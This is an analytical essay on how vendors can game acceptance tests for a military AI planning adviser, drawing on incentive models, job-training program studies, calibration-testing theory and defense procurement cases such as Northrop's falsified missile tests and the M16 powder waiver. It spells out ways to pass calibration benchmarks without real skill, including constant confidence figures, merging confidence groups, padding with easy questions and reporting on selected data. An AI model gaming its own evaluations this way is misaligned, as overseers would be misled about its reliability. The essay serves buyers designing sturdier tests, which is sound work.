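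Suppose the army now pays 1,000 and switches to a test that nobody can game. If it keeps the threshold at 80, the vendor's cost would be 3,200, so the vendor declines the contract. If it lowers the threshold to 44, the vendor's cost is 968, so the vendor accepts and delivers 44 points of quality, more than twice as many as before. A buyer can therefore get a much better deal by requiring a lower score on a more reliable test.

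A threshold also gives the vendor no reason to exceed it and a strong reason to rearrange results that fall near it. Gibbons describes how division managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services they had not yet received.

The army could instead pay *b* for every point. The vendor then adds points of each kind until the next one costs *b*, so *q* = *b* and *g* = *kb*. A payment of 20 per point produces the same 20 points of quality and 60 of gaming. At 25 per point, quality rises to 25 and gaming to 75. The army wastes money because it pays for three gamed points with every real one, and its efficient rate is only a quarter of what it would be if gaming were impossible. But quality still rises with the payment, and without payment the vendor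 in this model would supply none. Gibbons cites a real company that installed car windshields, where output increased after a switch from salaries to pay per piece. He cautions that few jobs are so narrowly defined and easy to monitor.

The army usually won't know *k*, so it can't divide the score by four to learn the true quality, and *k* differs between vendors. At 20 per point, a vendor with *k* = 1 would score 40 while its rival with *k* = 3 scored 80, although both had supplied 20 points of quality. The army would get some improvement from each vendor but couldn't use the scores to choose between them.

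For quality to fall, gaming has to take effort away from real work. Gibbons notes that treating the costs of actions as separate, as above, leaves out competition for the agent's attention. Suppose instead that the vendor has 40 engineer-weeks, all of which it will spend on the adviser. A week of real work adds one point to both quality and the score, while a week of gaming adds three points to the score alone. Without a named metric, the vendor spends every week on real work and reaches a quality of 40. If the army requires a score of 80, the vendor has to move 20 weeks to gaming. It again ends up with 20 real points and 60 gamed ones, but here the requirement has cut quality from 40 to 20.

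That loss occurs only if the vendor would have worked on quality anyway and gaming took up the same engineers' time. These conditions are more likely to hold together for a vendor with a fixed team and a close deadline than for one that can hire more people.

### What job-training centers did

Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, studied a federal program whose managers faced a problem like the army's. Under a 1982 law, more than 620 local centers trained disadvantaged people for work. The Department of Labor wanted lasting gains in earnings, but its main early measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center closed their case. Centers that beat their standard received modest budget increases. The centers were public agencies, and a defense vendor would usually have more money at stake.

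The centers could choose when to close a case. Under the previous program, some trainees had stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with it, so the department required centers to close a case after 90 days without training. Centers tended to close the cases of employed trainees on the last day of training, and to keep other cases open until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. If centers had been unable to choose the timing, their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average.

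The centers also responded to the threshold. Toward the end of the year, a center just above its standard tended to keep unemployed trainees enrolled until the next year. A center far above or far below its standard closed more of those cases right away, because a few more failures would not change its award.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) tested whether this gaming was just harmless paperwork and found that it hurt the program's true goal. The centers that gamed most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke's explanation is that staff who watch for the best closing date have less time for training, which matches the shared budget in the worked example. Weak centers may also be more tempted to game, which would produce a similar pattern.

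In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke devised a test of Goodhart's law. They compared the correlation between a measure and the true goal before and after rewards began, because gaming should weaken that correlation. Data from a public organization were consistent with this prediction. A defense agency could run the same test on a benchmark, but only if it had recorded how well models performed in the field before it named the benchmark in a contract.

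In 1990 the Department of Labor began measuring employment over the three months after a case closed. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered Courty and Marschke's questions about the change said their staff then began monitoring trainees throughout those three months. Some centers paid for childcare or transportation, or urged employers to keep a trainee until the third month. They made no contact after that. Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs. Courty and Marschke concluded that officials can't foresee how people will game a measure, so they have to try it, watch what happens and revise it.

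Other job-training research is divided on how much harm gaming does. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed the evidence and found that incentives mostly failed to increase the programs' average benefit but did encourage cream skimming, in which a program picks the people most likely to score well. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied contracts that moved from partial to full payment by results, which is closer to a vendor's situation. They also found cream skimming and other gaming, but these had little effect on outcomes. Full payment by results appeared to increase job placements among the more employable clients, though the jobs did not last longer. This fits the version of the model with separate costs, in which paying for one result doesn't harm another.

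### Measures in defense analysis

*Goodhart's Law* (Stumborg, Blasius and colleagues, 2022), a report from the defense research organization CNA, describes manipulated measures as a pervasive problem in defense analysis. Its examples include body counts in Vietnam and readiness rates for modern fighter aircraft. The report distinguishes measures of effectiveness, which directly capture the effect the military wants, from measures of performance, which only correlate with it. Analysts often settle for measures of performance because these are easier to collect, but they are also easier to manipulate.

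ECE on benchmark X is a measure of performance. To measure effectiveness, the army would have to find out whether its staff make better plans with the adviser than without it. Stumborg and colleagues recommend measures of effectiveness wherever practicable, but these can be slow and expensive. A controlled experiment at just 16 of the job-training centers took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million. The army could get an answer sooner by running planning exercises in which only half the teams had the adviser. But by the time it had graded enough plans to see a difference, the vendor might have replaced the model.

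## Why a calibration test can be passed without knowledge

A vendor's adviser can get a perfect calibration score even if it cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and attaches "70%" to every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but an officer who asks about a particular bridge learns from the 70% only how often the adviser is right overall.

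A second adviser also gets 700 right. It states 95% confidence in half of its answers and is right on 95% of them, and it states 45% confidence in the other half and is right on 45%. Its ECE is also zero, but an officer can act on the high-confidence answers and check the rest.

The second adviser has better resolution, meaning that its stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE doesn't measure resolution. *Calibration*, a survey of the theory by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives the example of a place where dry and wet days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated. One who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is not, because it rains every time the forecast is 90%. Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would still prefer the second forecaster.

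### The Brier score

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article by the meteorologist Glenn Brier, does reward resolution. It is the average squared gap between each stated confidence *rᵢ* and the result *yᵢ*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. The adviser that always says 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while the adviser that separates its answers scores 0.1475.

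The Brier score also gives a vendor no reason to misstate confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the adviser states *r*, the expected score is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Changing *r* affects only the first term, which is smallest when *r* equals *p*. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the Brier score into three parts. With *a* for overall accuracy and the same groups as for ECE, the split is

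$$\mathrm{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{conf}_b-\mathrm{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\mathrm{acc}_b-a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The formula is exact if all answers in a group have the same confidence. Reliability is a squared version of what ECE measures, so a low figure is good here. Uncertainty depends only on how often the adviser is right. The table applies the formula to the two advisers above and to the army's planning adviser, which failed its contract with an ECE of 0.070.

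| Adviser | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% right, always says 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 70% right, says 95% or 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2100 | 0.1475 |
| Planning adviser, 78% right | 0.070 | 0.0052 | 0.0103 | 0.1716 | 0.1665 |
| Planning adviser, always says 78% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1716 | 0.1716 |

The last two rows show how the army's contract could do harm. The planning adviser has some ability to recognize its weaker answers. If the vendor removes that ability and attaches 78% confidence to every answer, the adviser passes the calibration test. The Brier score correctly ranks the original version above the altered one, but only by a narrow margin.

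A required Brier score also has weaknesses. An adviser that is right on 95% of an easy test and always says 95% scores 0.0475, far better than anything in the table, even though its forecasts have no resolution. Foster and Vohra explain in their survey that no fixed threshold can solve this, because the best attainable score depends on how predictable the events are, which the tester usually doesn't know. They recommend proper scoring rules for comparing forecasters, not for validating one.

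An adviser also chooses the answers it assigns confidence to. If it answered every question with obvious nonsense and stated 0% confidence each time, both its Brier score and its ECE would be perfect. A buyer therefore has to require accuracy as well.

### Choosing the groups and adding easy questions

Because the army's contract doesn't fix the confidence groups, the vendor could get the planning adviser to pass by putting all its answers into one group. Merging just the 55% and 75% groups would also be enough. The merged group has an average confidence of 67% and an accuracy of 68%, so the two groups' errors nearly cancel and ECE falls from 0.070 to 0.040.

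Merging groups cannot raise ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel and errors in the same direction add up to the same total. Giving every answer the same confidence figure merges all the groups. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never worsens the score on ECE or the other standard calibration measures, whatever the outcomes.

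Very narrow groups cause the opposite problem. Hartline and colleagues describe events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows and states each exact probability never repeats a figure, so every forecast forms its own group, with an accuracy of either 0% or 100%. The resulting ECE is at least 0.33. On 1,000 such events, a forecaster who always says 50% would have an ECE of about 0.013.

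*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that ECE can also change sharply when forecasts barely move. If an adviser assigns 50% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 50 right, its ECE is zero. If it had instead assigned 50.1% to the right answers and 49.9% to the wrong ones, and a boundary between confidence groups lay at 50%, its ECE would be about 0.5. A vendor that is allowed to choose the boundaries after seeing the results can look for ones that hide its errors.

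A vendor can also pass by adding easy questions, which dilute the adviser's errors on the rest. Suppose the vendor supplies the test suite, as the Department of Energy's model clause may allow, and adds 500 questions that the planning adviser always answers correctly with 100% confidence. The adviser's ECE then falls from 0.070 to 0.047.

The vendor can get a better score by understating the adviser's confidence. If the adviser gives 95% confidence to the easy answers, they join the group in which it was overconfident, the extra right answers offset some of the wrong ones, and ECE falls to 0.030. The adviser is no more reliable on the hard questions, where officers most need help.

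### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

To use a constant figure, a vendor has to know roughly how often the adviser is right. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that in some settings a forecaster doesn't need to know even that. For example, a tool might state each morning the chance that a supply convoy will arrive on time, then get the result each evening. Even if it has no information about roads, weather or the enemy, it can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the pattern of arrivals, by choosing some forecasts at random.

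The randomness is necessary because an opponent who knew a forecaster's fixed rule could delay the convoy whenever the forecast was 50% or higher and let it through otherwise, making the forecasts badly wrong forever. Foster and Vohra call this opponent Nature. It represents the worst possible sequence of events, so a method that works against Nature works against any sequence.

Their 2011 survey gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version:

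1. Allow only a fixed list of forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and fix the number of days. Each side then has a finite number of strategies. The forecaster tries to keep the calibration error low, and Nature tries to raise it.

2. Suppose that Nature has to announce its strategy first. The strategy may involve chance, for example "on time with probability 63% after a late day." The forecaster can now work out the true probability for each day and round it to the nearest forecast on the list, here 60%.

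3. On all the days when the forecaster says 60%, the true probability is between 55% and 65%. Over many such days, the convoy will be on time at about that rate. The remaining error comes from rounding and luck, and it shrinks with a finer list and more days.

4. Now apply the minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory. In a finite game where one side's loss is the other's gain, and both may randomize, neither side benefits from making the other announce its strategy first. The forecaster can keep the error low when Nature goes first. So there must be a randomized strategy that keeps the error low when the forecaster knows nothing about Nature's plan.

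The proof shows that such a strategy exists but does not construct it. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives an explicit strategy for passing a weaker test, which only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. The forecaster starts at 50%, then forecasts 100% whenever past forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high.

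Suppose the convoy arrives on time on the first day. The forecast total is now half an arrival too low, so the forecaster says 100% on the second day. If the convoy arrives, the total stays half an arrival too low, and if it doesn't, the total becomes half an arrival too high. The total error never exceeds one half, so after 1,000 days the average error is at most 0.0005, even though the forecaster has recklessly said 0% or 100% every day after the first.

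Passing a full calibration test can take much longer. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Foster and Vohra's method guarantees that total error over *T* forecasts grows no faster than *T*^(2/3), so the average error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*T*^(1/3). Ignoring constants, guaranteeing an average error of 0.05 would take 8,000 forecasts, or about 22 years of daily convoys. Later researchers have improved the guarantee, which covers the worst possible sequence. If convoys arrive at a fairly steady rate, a forecaster who just states the past average will pass much sooner.

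### Stricter tests

A buyer might respond by adding more checks. Suppose the convoy alternates between two late days and two on-time days. A constant forecast of 50% passes a calibration test, and still passes if the tester checks odd and even days separately. It fails if the tester looks only at days that follow two late ones, because the convoy is always on time on those days.

Adding more checks catches a lazy forecaster but not necessarily a clever one. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) gives a forecasting method for the case where an inspector picks such checks at random, with odds the forecaster knows. On any sequence of outcomes, the method passes almost every check the inspector might pick. A forecaster can also pass all the checks on any list at once, even if the list is infinite.

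Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, extended the result beyond calibration. He proved that if a forecaster who states the true probabilities will almost always pass a test, an ignorant forecaster can almost always pass it too, on every sequence of outcomes. The argument is the one above, with passing or failing in place of calibration error. A forecaster who knew Nature's strategy could state the true probabilities and almost always pass, and the minimax theorem again shows that a forecaster can do as well without knowing it.

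Sandroni's theorem covers tests that end after a set time. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no deadline, provided the tester judges only the outcomes and forecasts so far. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) allows the tester to wait for the entire infinite record before deciding. For forecasts made one period at a time, its theorem covers practically any test someone could write down.

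Olszewski and Sandroni also present their theorem as a contract, which makes it similar to the army's problem. The buyer pays the forecaster at the start and imposes a penalty if the test later rejects the forecasts. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the test wrongly rejects a true expert up to 5% of the time. The expert may expect to lose 5, so the buyer has to pay at least 5. But an ignorant forecaster can also reduce the risk of rejection to almost 5%, so any fee above 5 attracts ignorant forecasters too. Doubling the penalty doesn't screen them out, because it doubles the fee that both kinds of forecaster need.

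### Ways around the theorems

The theorems concern a tester who judges one forecaster and knows nothing about the events. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) showed that comparing forecasters gives the tester much more power. Suppose one forecaster says 40% on certain days and another says 30% on the same days. The true frequency can't be both 40% and 30%, so if they keep disagreeing, at least one will fail. A true expert always passes this test in the long run. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside a true expert fails for all but a small set of the ways events might behave.

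Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, reached a similar result with a test that ends after a fixed time and identifies which of two experts is informed. But a buyer may not have an informed expert to compare with. Foster and Vohra's survey cites a proof that forecasters can independently pass such a comparison even if none of them knows the truth. Comparison may also reveal little about two AI vendors that build on the same underlying model, because their advisers will tend to make the same mistakes.

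A tester can also limit what the forecaster may assume. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) shows why this helps by describing a seemingly sensible test that a forecaster can pass without knowledge. The forecaster passes if the actual sequence of outcomes was more likely under the forecaster's probabilities than under a benchmark's. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 possible sequences. An ignorant forecaster can copy the benchmark, pick one sequence at random, declare it impossible and spread its probability over the rest. The forecast then makes each of the other 1,023 sequences slightly more likely than the benchmark does, so the forecaster passes about 99.9% of the time.

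Pomatto's solution is to accept only forecasts that fit a stated theory of the events. For example, the army might assume that a convoy's chance of arriving depends only on what happened the day before. The strange forecast that rules out one sequence doesn't fit this theory, so the tester can reject it at once. The tester then compares the remaining forecasts with those of an imaginary observer who starts with only vague beliefs about which version of the theory is true. Pomatto proved that tests of this kind are the hardest to manipulate, and worked out which theories make a reliable test possible. A useful theory is much harder to state for a mixed set of planning questions than for convoys.

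Another approach is to require the forecaster to submit a complete theory at the start, including what it would predict after events that never happen. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, used this requirement to construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't reliably pass. A buyer that holds a copy of an AI model could get similar information by running the model on invented histories, but a buyer that sees only its daily forecasts could not. Foster and Vohra warn that some tests in this family may take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

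Limits on computing power can also make it impractical to pass a test without knowledge. Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed a simple test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving a hard computational problem. The tester reads the outcomes as a large number followed by its factors, and fails any forecaster who gave a low probability to a correct list of factors. This result offers less protection for ordinary calibration tests, since Lehrer's method for passing a finite list of checks is an explicit procedure.

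Keeping the test secret only partly helps. If the forecaster knows how likely the tester is to use each test, the random choice amounts to one known test and the theorems still apply. But Olszewski and Sandroni proved that no single strategy lets an ignorant forecaster pass every possible test. A vendor that can't guess which tests the army is likely to use is therefore not guaranteed to pass.

### Calibration measures that reward the truth

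A forecaster who knows the true probabilities may also get a better expected score by misreporting them. Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if such a forecaster gets the best expected score, or close to it, by reporting the true probabilities. They found that ECE and the other standard calibration measures fail this requirement by a wide margin.

Their main example can be restated with convoys. Each day a forecaster predicts, in order, whether each of three convoys will arrive on time. The first is equally likely to be on time or late, the second is certain to be late and the third is certain to be on time. An honest forecaster gives them a 50%, 0% and 100% chance of arriving on time. If the first convoy is on time on 55 of 100 days, the 50% group is off by five points and makes up a third of the forecasts, so ECE is 0.017.

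A dishonest forecaster can get a calibration error of exactly zero. If the first convoy arrives, the forecaster also says 50% for the second, which is certain to be late, and if the first is late, the forecaster says 50% for the third, which is certain to arrive. Each day then adds one arrival and one delay to the 50% group. The forecaster has misstated 100 probabilities to correct for bad luck on 100 others. Padding a benchmark with easy questions and understating confidence on them works the same way.

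Haghtalab and colleagues proposed a measure that averages the calibration error over random subsets of the forecasts. A forecaster can't be sure that an error and its later correction will fall in the same subset, so it gains little by lying. An honest forecaster's score is then within a constant factor of the best possible score.

Hartline and colleagues found an exact solution for tests in which the forecaster makes all the predictions before seeing any outcomes, as on a benchmark. Their averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) splits the forecasts into two groups at a random point *q* between 0 and 1:

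$$\mathrm{ATB}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{t:\,r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{t:\,r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Big)^2\right)\right]$$

The tester adds up the errors in each of the two groups, squares the totals and averages the result over all possible values of *q*. The tester does not divide the squares by group size, which matters because ordinary calibration measures let a forecaster gain by moving forecasts between groups of different sizes. If the outcomes are independent, an honest forecaster's expected error from luck under ATB is the same however the forecasts are grouped. Lying can't reduce that error and may add to it.

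ATB removes the incentive to lie, but it barely rewards resolution. On 1,000 questions drawn at random from the mix that the first two advisers faced, the adviser that separates its answers has an expected ATB of about 0.00015, and the one that always gives 70% about 0.00021. Both figures shrink toward zero as the test grows, and luck would easily hide the difference. A buyer that names ATB instead of ECE would get more honest confidence figures, but they might still be useless.

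Gokul and colleagues proved that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be exactly truthful if it also reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. Suppose that 20 convoys each have a 50% chance of arriving on time, and all of them are late, which has a chance of about one in a million. The next 20 are certain to be on time. An honest forecaster has now said 50% twenty times with no on-time arrivals. By saying 50% for the next 20 as well, instead of an honest 100%, the forecaster can make the record look perfect. Such opportunities are too rare to matter much in practice. Gokul and colleagues also constructed measures for which the advantage of lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. These measures include a small amount of the Brier score.

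### What carries over to a contract

Unlike in the convoy forecasts, the adviser answers all 1,000 questions in Benchmark X without learning which answers were right, so it can't use later forecasts to correct for earlier errors. Foster and Vohra's strategy and its extensions therefore don't apply to a sealed test that the vendor takes once. They are more relevant to a hosted adviser that the army monitors for years, if the vendor sees the results as they come in.

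The constant-confidence trick works on a sealed test if the vendor can estimate how hard the test will be. When an adviser gives the same confidence for every answer, its ECE is the gap between that confidence and its accuracy on the test. To get below 0.05, the vendor has to predict that accuracy to within five percentage points. Suppose the vendor tries the adviser on 400 similar questions, finds that it gets 70% right, and has it state 70% confidence throughout the real test. Allowing for luck in both the trial and the test, the adviser will pass more than nine times in ten. Keeping the questions secret prevents memorization, but it doesn't prevent this trick unless the vendor is also unfamiliar with their difficulty.

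The theorems cover only tests that almost never reject a forecaster who states the true probabilities, even one who honestly says 50% about a coin toss. The army can be stricter when it buys a planning adviser. It can set a minimum resolution requirement and reject an adviser that sincerely gives every answer 70%, because officers couldn't use that to decide which answers to check. The risk is that on questions where nobody could do better, this requirement would reject an honest adviser and give its vendor a reason to find some other way to raise the score.

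## Defense acceptance tests that misled the buyer

Defense buyers relied on required test results long before they bought AI, and investigators have documented cases in which good results gave a false picture of the product. In the five cases below, the vendor's conduct ranges from inventing data to delivering what the buyer had asked for. In all but the first, officials on the buyer's side knew the evidence was weak or had helped to make it so.

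### Northrop's falsified tests

In the 1980s, a small Northrop plant in California made flight data transmitters, which were guidance parts for the Air Force's nuclear-armed Air Launched Cruise Missile. Northrop had to screen out defective transmitters by exposing them to heat and cold, and then run acceptance tests.

Two former quality assurance employees, Leocadio Barajas and Patricia Meyer, sued Northrop in November 1987 under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue a contractor on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The Los Angeles Times' *Northrop Faked Missile Tests, U.S. Says in Suit* summarizes their allegations that technicians did not read the results of the heat and cold test from 1981 to 1983, and regularly falsified the result when a unit failed from 1983 to 1986. They also alleged that Northrop skipped parts of the acceptance tests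 on virtually every transmitter made between 1981 and 1986 and made up the data. Northrop shipped about 1,764 of these transmitters, at $8,000 to $9,000 each.

In February 1990 Northrop pleaded guilty to 34 counts of fraud and paid $17 million in fines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Northrop Will Pay $8 Million in Suit Alleging Test Fraud*, the company admitted testing the transmitters improperly and giving the Air Force false data to show that they passed. The counts also covered parts for the Harrier jet. The Los Angeles Times' *Guilty Plea Made in Defense Fraud Case* reports that Howard Hyde, a former senior engineer, admitted helping to falsify vibration results for 189 assemblies that stabilized the aircraft, for which the government had paid $1.6 million.

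One claim remained an allegation. The employees said Northrop had knowingly used a gyroscope fluid that would freeze above minus 65 degrees, although the contract required the system to work at that temperature. The Justice Department joined their suit but excluded this claim, which became a separate case.

It is also unclear how badly the transmitters worked. Northrop insisted that they were operating effectively, and its spokesman cited a 1987 GAO report as evidence of their reliability. A lawyer for the employees replied that the same report had found nine in ten transmitters out of specification. Air Force officials later told Congress that the devices did not meet the specification and had operating problems. A part may work even if its test result was invented, but that result gives the buyer no reason to believe it does.

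The plant manager took part in the fraud, and Frank Lynch, a former Northrop vice chairman, said this was why employees had gone to the Air Force instead of to management. But the Los Angeles Times reports that Barajas and Meyer also complained inside the company, and that Northrop fired them after they went to federal agents. Meyer ran out of money and lived for a time in a national forest with her two children.

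Northrop closed the plant and fired the employees involved, and the manager was sentenced to three years in prison. The company agreed to pay $8 million to settle the civil suit, of which Barajas and Meyer would receive between 15% and 25%. It also agreed to pay them $750,000 for firing them, and was negotiating to replace the suspect parts at a cost of $10 million. In all, the case would cost Northrop nearly $36 million, on transmitter work worth about $20 million.

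The plea also benefited Northrop. Under the agreement, described in GAO's *Defense Procurement Fraud* (1992), the US attorney dropped certain other criminal investigations of the company in the same district. The government also neither suspended nor debarred Northrop, so it remained eligible for new contracts, according to *Federal Contractor Misconduct*, a 2002 report by the advocacy group Project On Government Oversight. A federal prosecutor had written to the Air Force that if any case cried out for debarment, this one did.

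### The M16 rifle and the easier powder

Colt's, which made the M16 rifle, could pass the acceptance test without inventing results because the Army let it run the test under easier conditions. The specification limited the rifle's cyclic rate, the speed at which it fires on automatic, to 850 rounds a minute. In 1964 the Army approved a new type of gunpowder for M16 cartridges, called ball powder, without measuring cyclic rate in the tests that led to the approval. Ball powder made the rifle fire faster than IMR powder, which was used in the cartridges with which the firm Cooper-MacDonald had demonstrated and tested the weapon.

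The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) records that a Colt's representative warned a joint military committee in March 1964, before the approval, that ball powder pushed the rifle over the limit. In June, Colt's obtained a waiver to deliver rifles that fired up to 900 rounds a minute. It kept using IMR powder in its acceptance tests, but about 89 million of the roughly 99 million rounds that troops used in Vietnam up to September 1966 contained ball powder.

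Colt's told the Army that more than half of its rifles would fail on cyclic rate if it had to test them with both powders. In October 1967, a House subcommittee concluded that officials as senior as an assistant secretary of defense had knowingly accepted rifles that would not pass the approved test. The Army panel agreed because it found no evidence to the contrary, even though it had an obvious interest in disputing the finding. It rejected the subcommittee's charge that the failure to fix the ammunition bordered on criminal negligence.

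Accounts differ on whether the Army told Colt's to use the older powder or only allowed it. The firearms writer Christopher Bartocci states in a 2006 magazine article that Colt's used it "by instruction of the Army." The subcommittee wrote only that Colt's "was allowed" to do so, and the panel accepted that wording. But the panel also mentions messages about "freezing" IMR ammunition for Colt's tests, which probably means reserving it. If so, the Army not only allowed the easier test but also arranged the ammunition for it.

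The arrangement may have been justified as a check on manufacturing. The Army's project manager believed that poor quality control at Colt's, not the powder, was causing the high cyclic rates, and using the same ammunition every time makes badly made rifles easier to spot. But passing such a test showed only that a rifle was well made, and the Army needed to know whether it would work with the cartridges soldiers had.

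The excess speed did matter. In Army tests in 1965 and 1966, M16s with the original buffer, the part that cushions the recoil, had 11.15 stoppages per 1,000 rounds. A nearly identical weapon from Colt's with a heavier buffer had 3.02. The Army began receiving M16s with the new buffer in December 1966.

It is less clear that ball powder caused failures to extract, the jams that soldiers feared most. In these jams, the empty cartridge case sticks in the chamber, and a soldier may have to knock it out with a cleaning rod. Bartocci partly blames ball powder, because it made the bolt unlock while chamber pressure was still high. The panel found that ball powder had increased total malfunctions, but attributed extraction failures to poor cleaning, worn parts and corroded chambers. In the U.S. Army test records, extraction failures fell sharply after the change to ball powder. The panel also learned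 that an inspection of the Marines' rifles had found about 65% unserviceable because of pitted chambers. An acceptance test with the right powder would therefore have caught the high cyclic rate but probably not the corrosion, which develops after delivery.

The Army had few chances to find that problem before the war. The military services ran about 250 tests of the M16, but only two were in a tropical environment, the only environment where soldiers used the rifle in combat.

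#### Why the factory and Panama results differed

After the new buffer arrived, Colt's switched to ball powder for almost all of its acceptance firing. The earlier use of IMR powder therefore doesn't explain a large gap between factory and field results in *M16 Rifle System Reliability and Quality Assurance Evaluation*, a 1968 report for the Army by Bruno, Krause and colleagues. The report compares the average number of rounds per malfunction in five settings.

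| Setting | Rounds per malfunction | How the testers got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Factory function test | 1,922 | Ball powder, 1967–68; includes rifles that failed the test |
| Factory endurance test | 3,040 | Ball powder; rifles that had passed the function test, which Colt's adjusted during firing |
| Troop training at three US bases | 2,293 | Both powders |
| Panama trials, January 1968 | 296 | Both powders; 512 with ball and 208 with IMR |
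| Southeast Asia | 12,400 | Troops probably did not report every malfunction |

The factory figure is 6.5 times the Panama figure. But the factory used only ball powder, so it is fairer to compare its figure with the 512 rounds that rifles achieved in Panama with the same powder. The factory figure is still nearly four times as high.

Panama's harsh conditions probably explain much of the difference in malfunctions. Testers there took the rifles through salt spray, swamps, rain forest and dust to imitate conditions in South Vietnam. Soldiers training in the United States had about as few malfunctions as factory staff did, so the change from factory staff to ordinary users doesn't seem to have mattered much.

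A short test of a new rifle would also miss how rifles become less reliable with more firing. In the trials, each rifle fired about 5,700 rounds, and malfunctions became more frequent after the first. With ball powder, a rifle in Panama had an 89% chance of firing its first 100 rounds without a malfunction. After its fifth malfunction, its chance of firing another 100 without one was only 44%.

In Panama, the advantage of IMR, the older type of powder, was also reversed. The new buffer slowed the rifle down, and IMR powder, by then a newer variety, often pushed too weakly to work the action properly. If Colt's had still been testing with IMR powder, the test might have made the rifle look worse than it was with the soldiers' ball ammunition. The buyer of an AI adviser faces a similar difficulty if the vendor tests the model with one set of instructions and the army runs it with another. The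 difference can raise or lower the score, and a later update can reverse the effect.

The figure from Southeast Asia is a reason not to assume that all field data is accurate. If the figure were right, the M16 would have been more than six times as reliable in a war as at the factory. Bruno and colleagues thought that some malfunctions had probably gone unreported. A soldier who clears a minor jam has little reason to fill in a form, and an officer who notices an AI adviser's mistake may likewise correct it without reporting it.

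Bruno and colleagues also found that the specification had no firm rule for rejecting rifles, which let Colt's resubmit them repeatedly. A mediocre rifle with a 30% chance of passing each attempt would have a 66% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts, even if nobody repaired it. Bruno and colleagues recommended safeguards against resubmission without effective repairs.

They still judged the M16 basically reliable, with a record roughly similar to that of the M14 rifle it replaced. In Panama, the M16 with ball powder usually fired more rounds than the M14 before its first malfunction, but fewer between later ones. They criticized the endurance test because its results did not represent the rifle's performance in the field. Even when a product is good, a misleading acceptance test makes its remaining faults harder for the buyer to find.

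In 1967 the Army gave the M16 a chrome-plated chamber to resist corrosion and tightened its test regulations. Its routine oversight of the factory had been slow. The House subcommittee found that the government inspector at Colt's tightened chamber inspections only after reading about the rifle's problems in newspapers, about six months after the project manager had received reports of excessive malfunctions. The stricter inspections showed that too many chambers failed to meet the specification. The panel agreed with this finding too.

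### The missile-defense sensor test

In June 1997, the Pentagon tested a sensor in space for a "kill vehicle," a device meant to destroy an incoming nuclear warhead by colliding with it. Boeing was developing the vehicle, and its subcontractor TRW wrote the software to tell a warhead from decoys. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) examines what the two companies told the government about the result.

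Program officials told GAO that they wanted to learn whether the sensor worked in space, whether it was accurately calibrated and how well it detected small differences in infrared emissions, and to collect signals for later analysis. They said they did not intend the test to show that the sensor met its requirements or to decide who won a contract, so it was not strictly an acceptance test. But Boeing was competing with another company to supply the vehicle, which gave both Boeing and TRW reason to want the result to look good.

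In August 1997, the contractors reported that the test had met its main objectives but noted some problems, including that the sensor had often detected targets where there were none. Briefing charts from December also listed a low probability of detecting targets, inconsistent sensor calibration in flight, and software identifications that did not always have high confidence.

The contractors had claimed that TRW's software picked out the mock warhead in a post-flight analysis. On April 1, 1998, they disclosed in writing that the analysis used only about a third of the target signals from the test, which was its most important limitation. TRW had also reduced the software's reference data to match the signals it was analyzing.

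A success rate on selected data applies only to that data, even if engineers had good reason to discard the rest, as when a sensor malfunctions. If the vendor of the army's planning adviser could choose 333 of the 1,000 questions in benchmark X after seeing the results, it could report 100% accuracy for an adviser that got 78% right overall.

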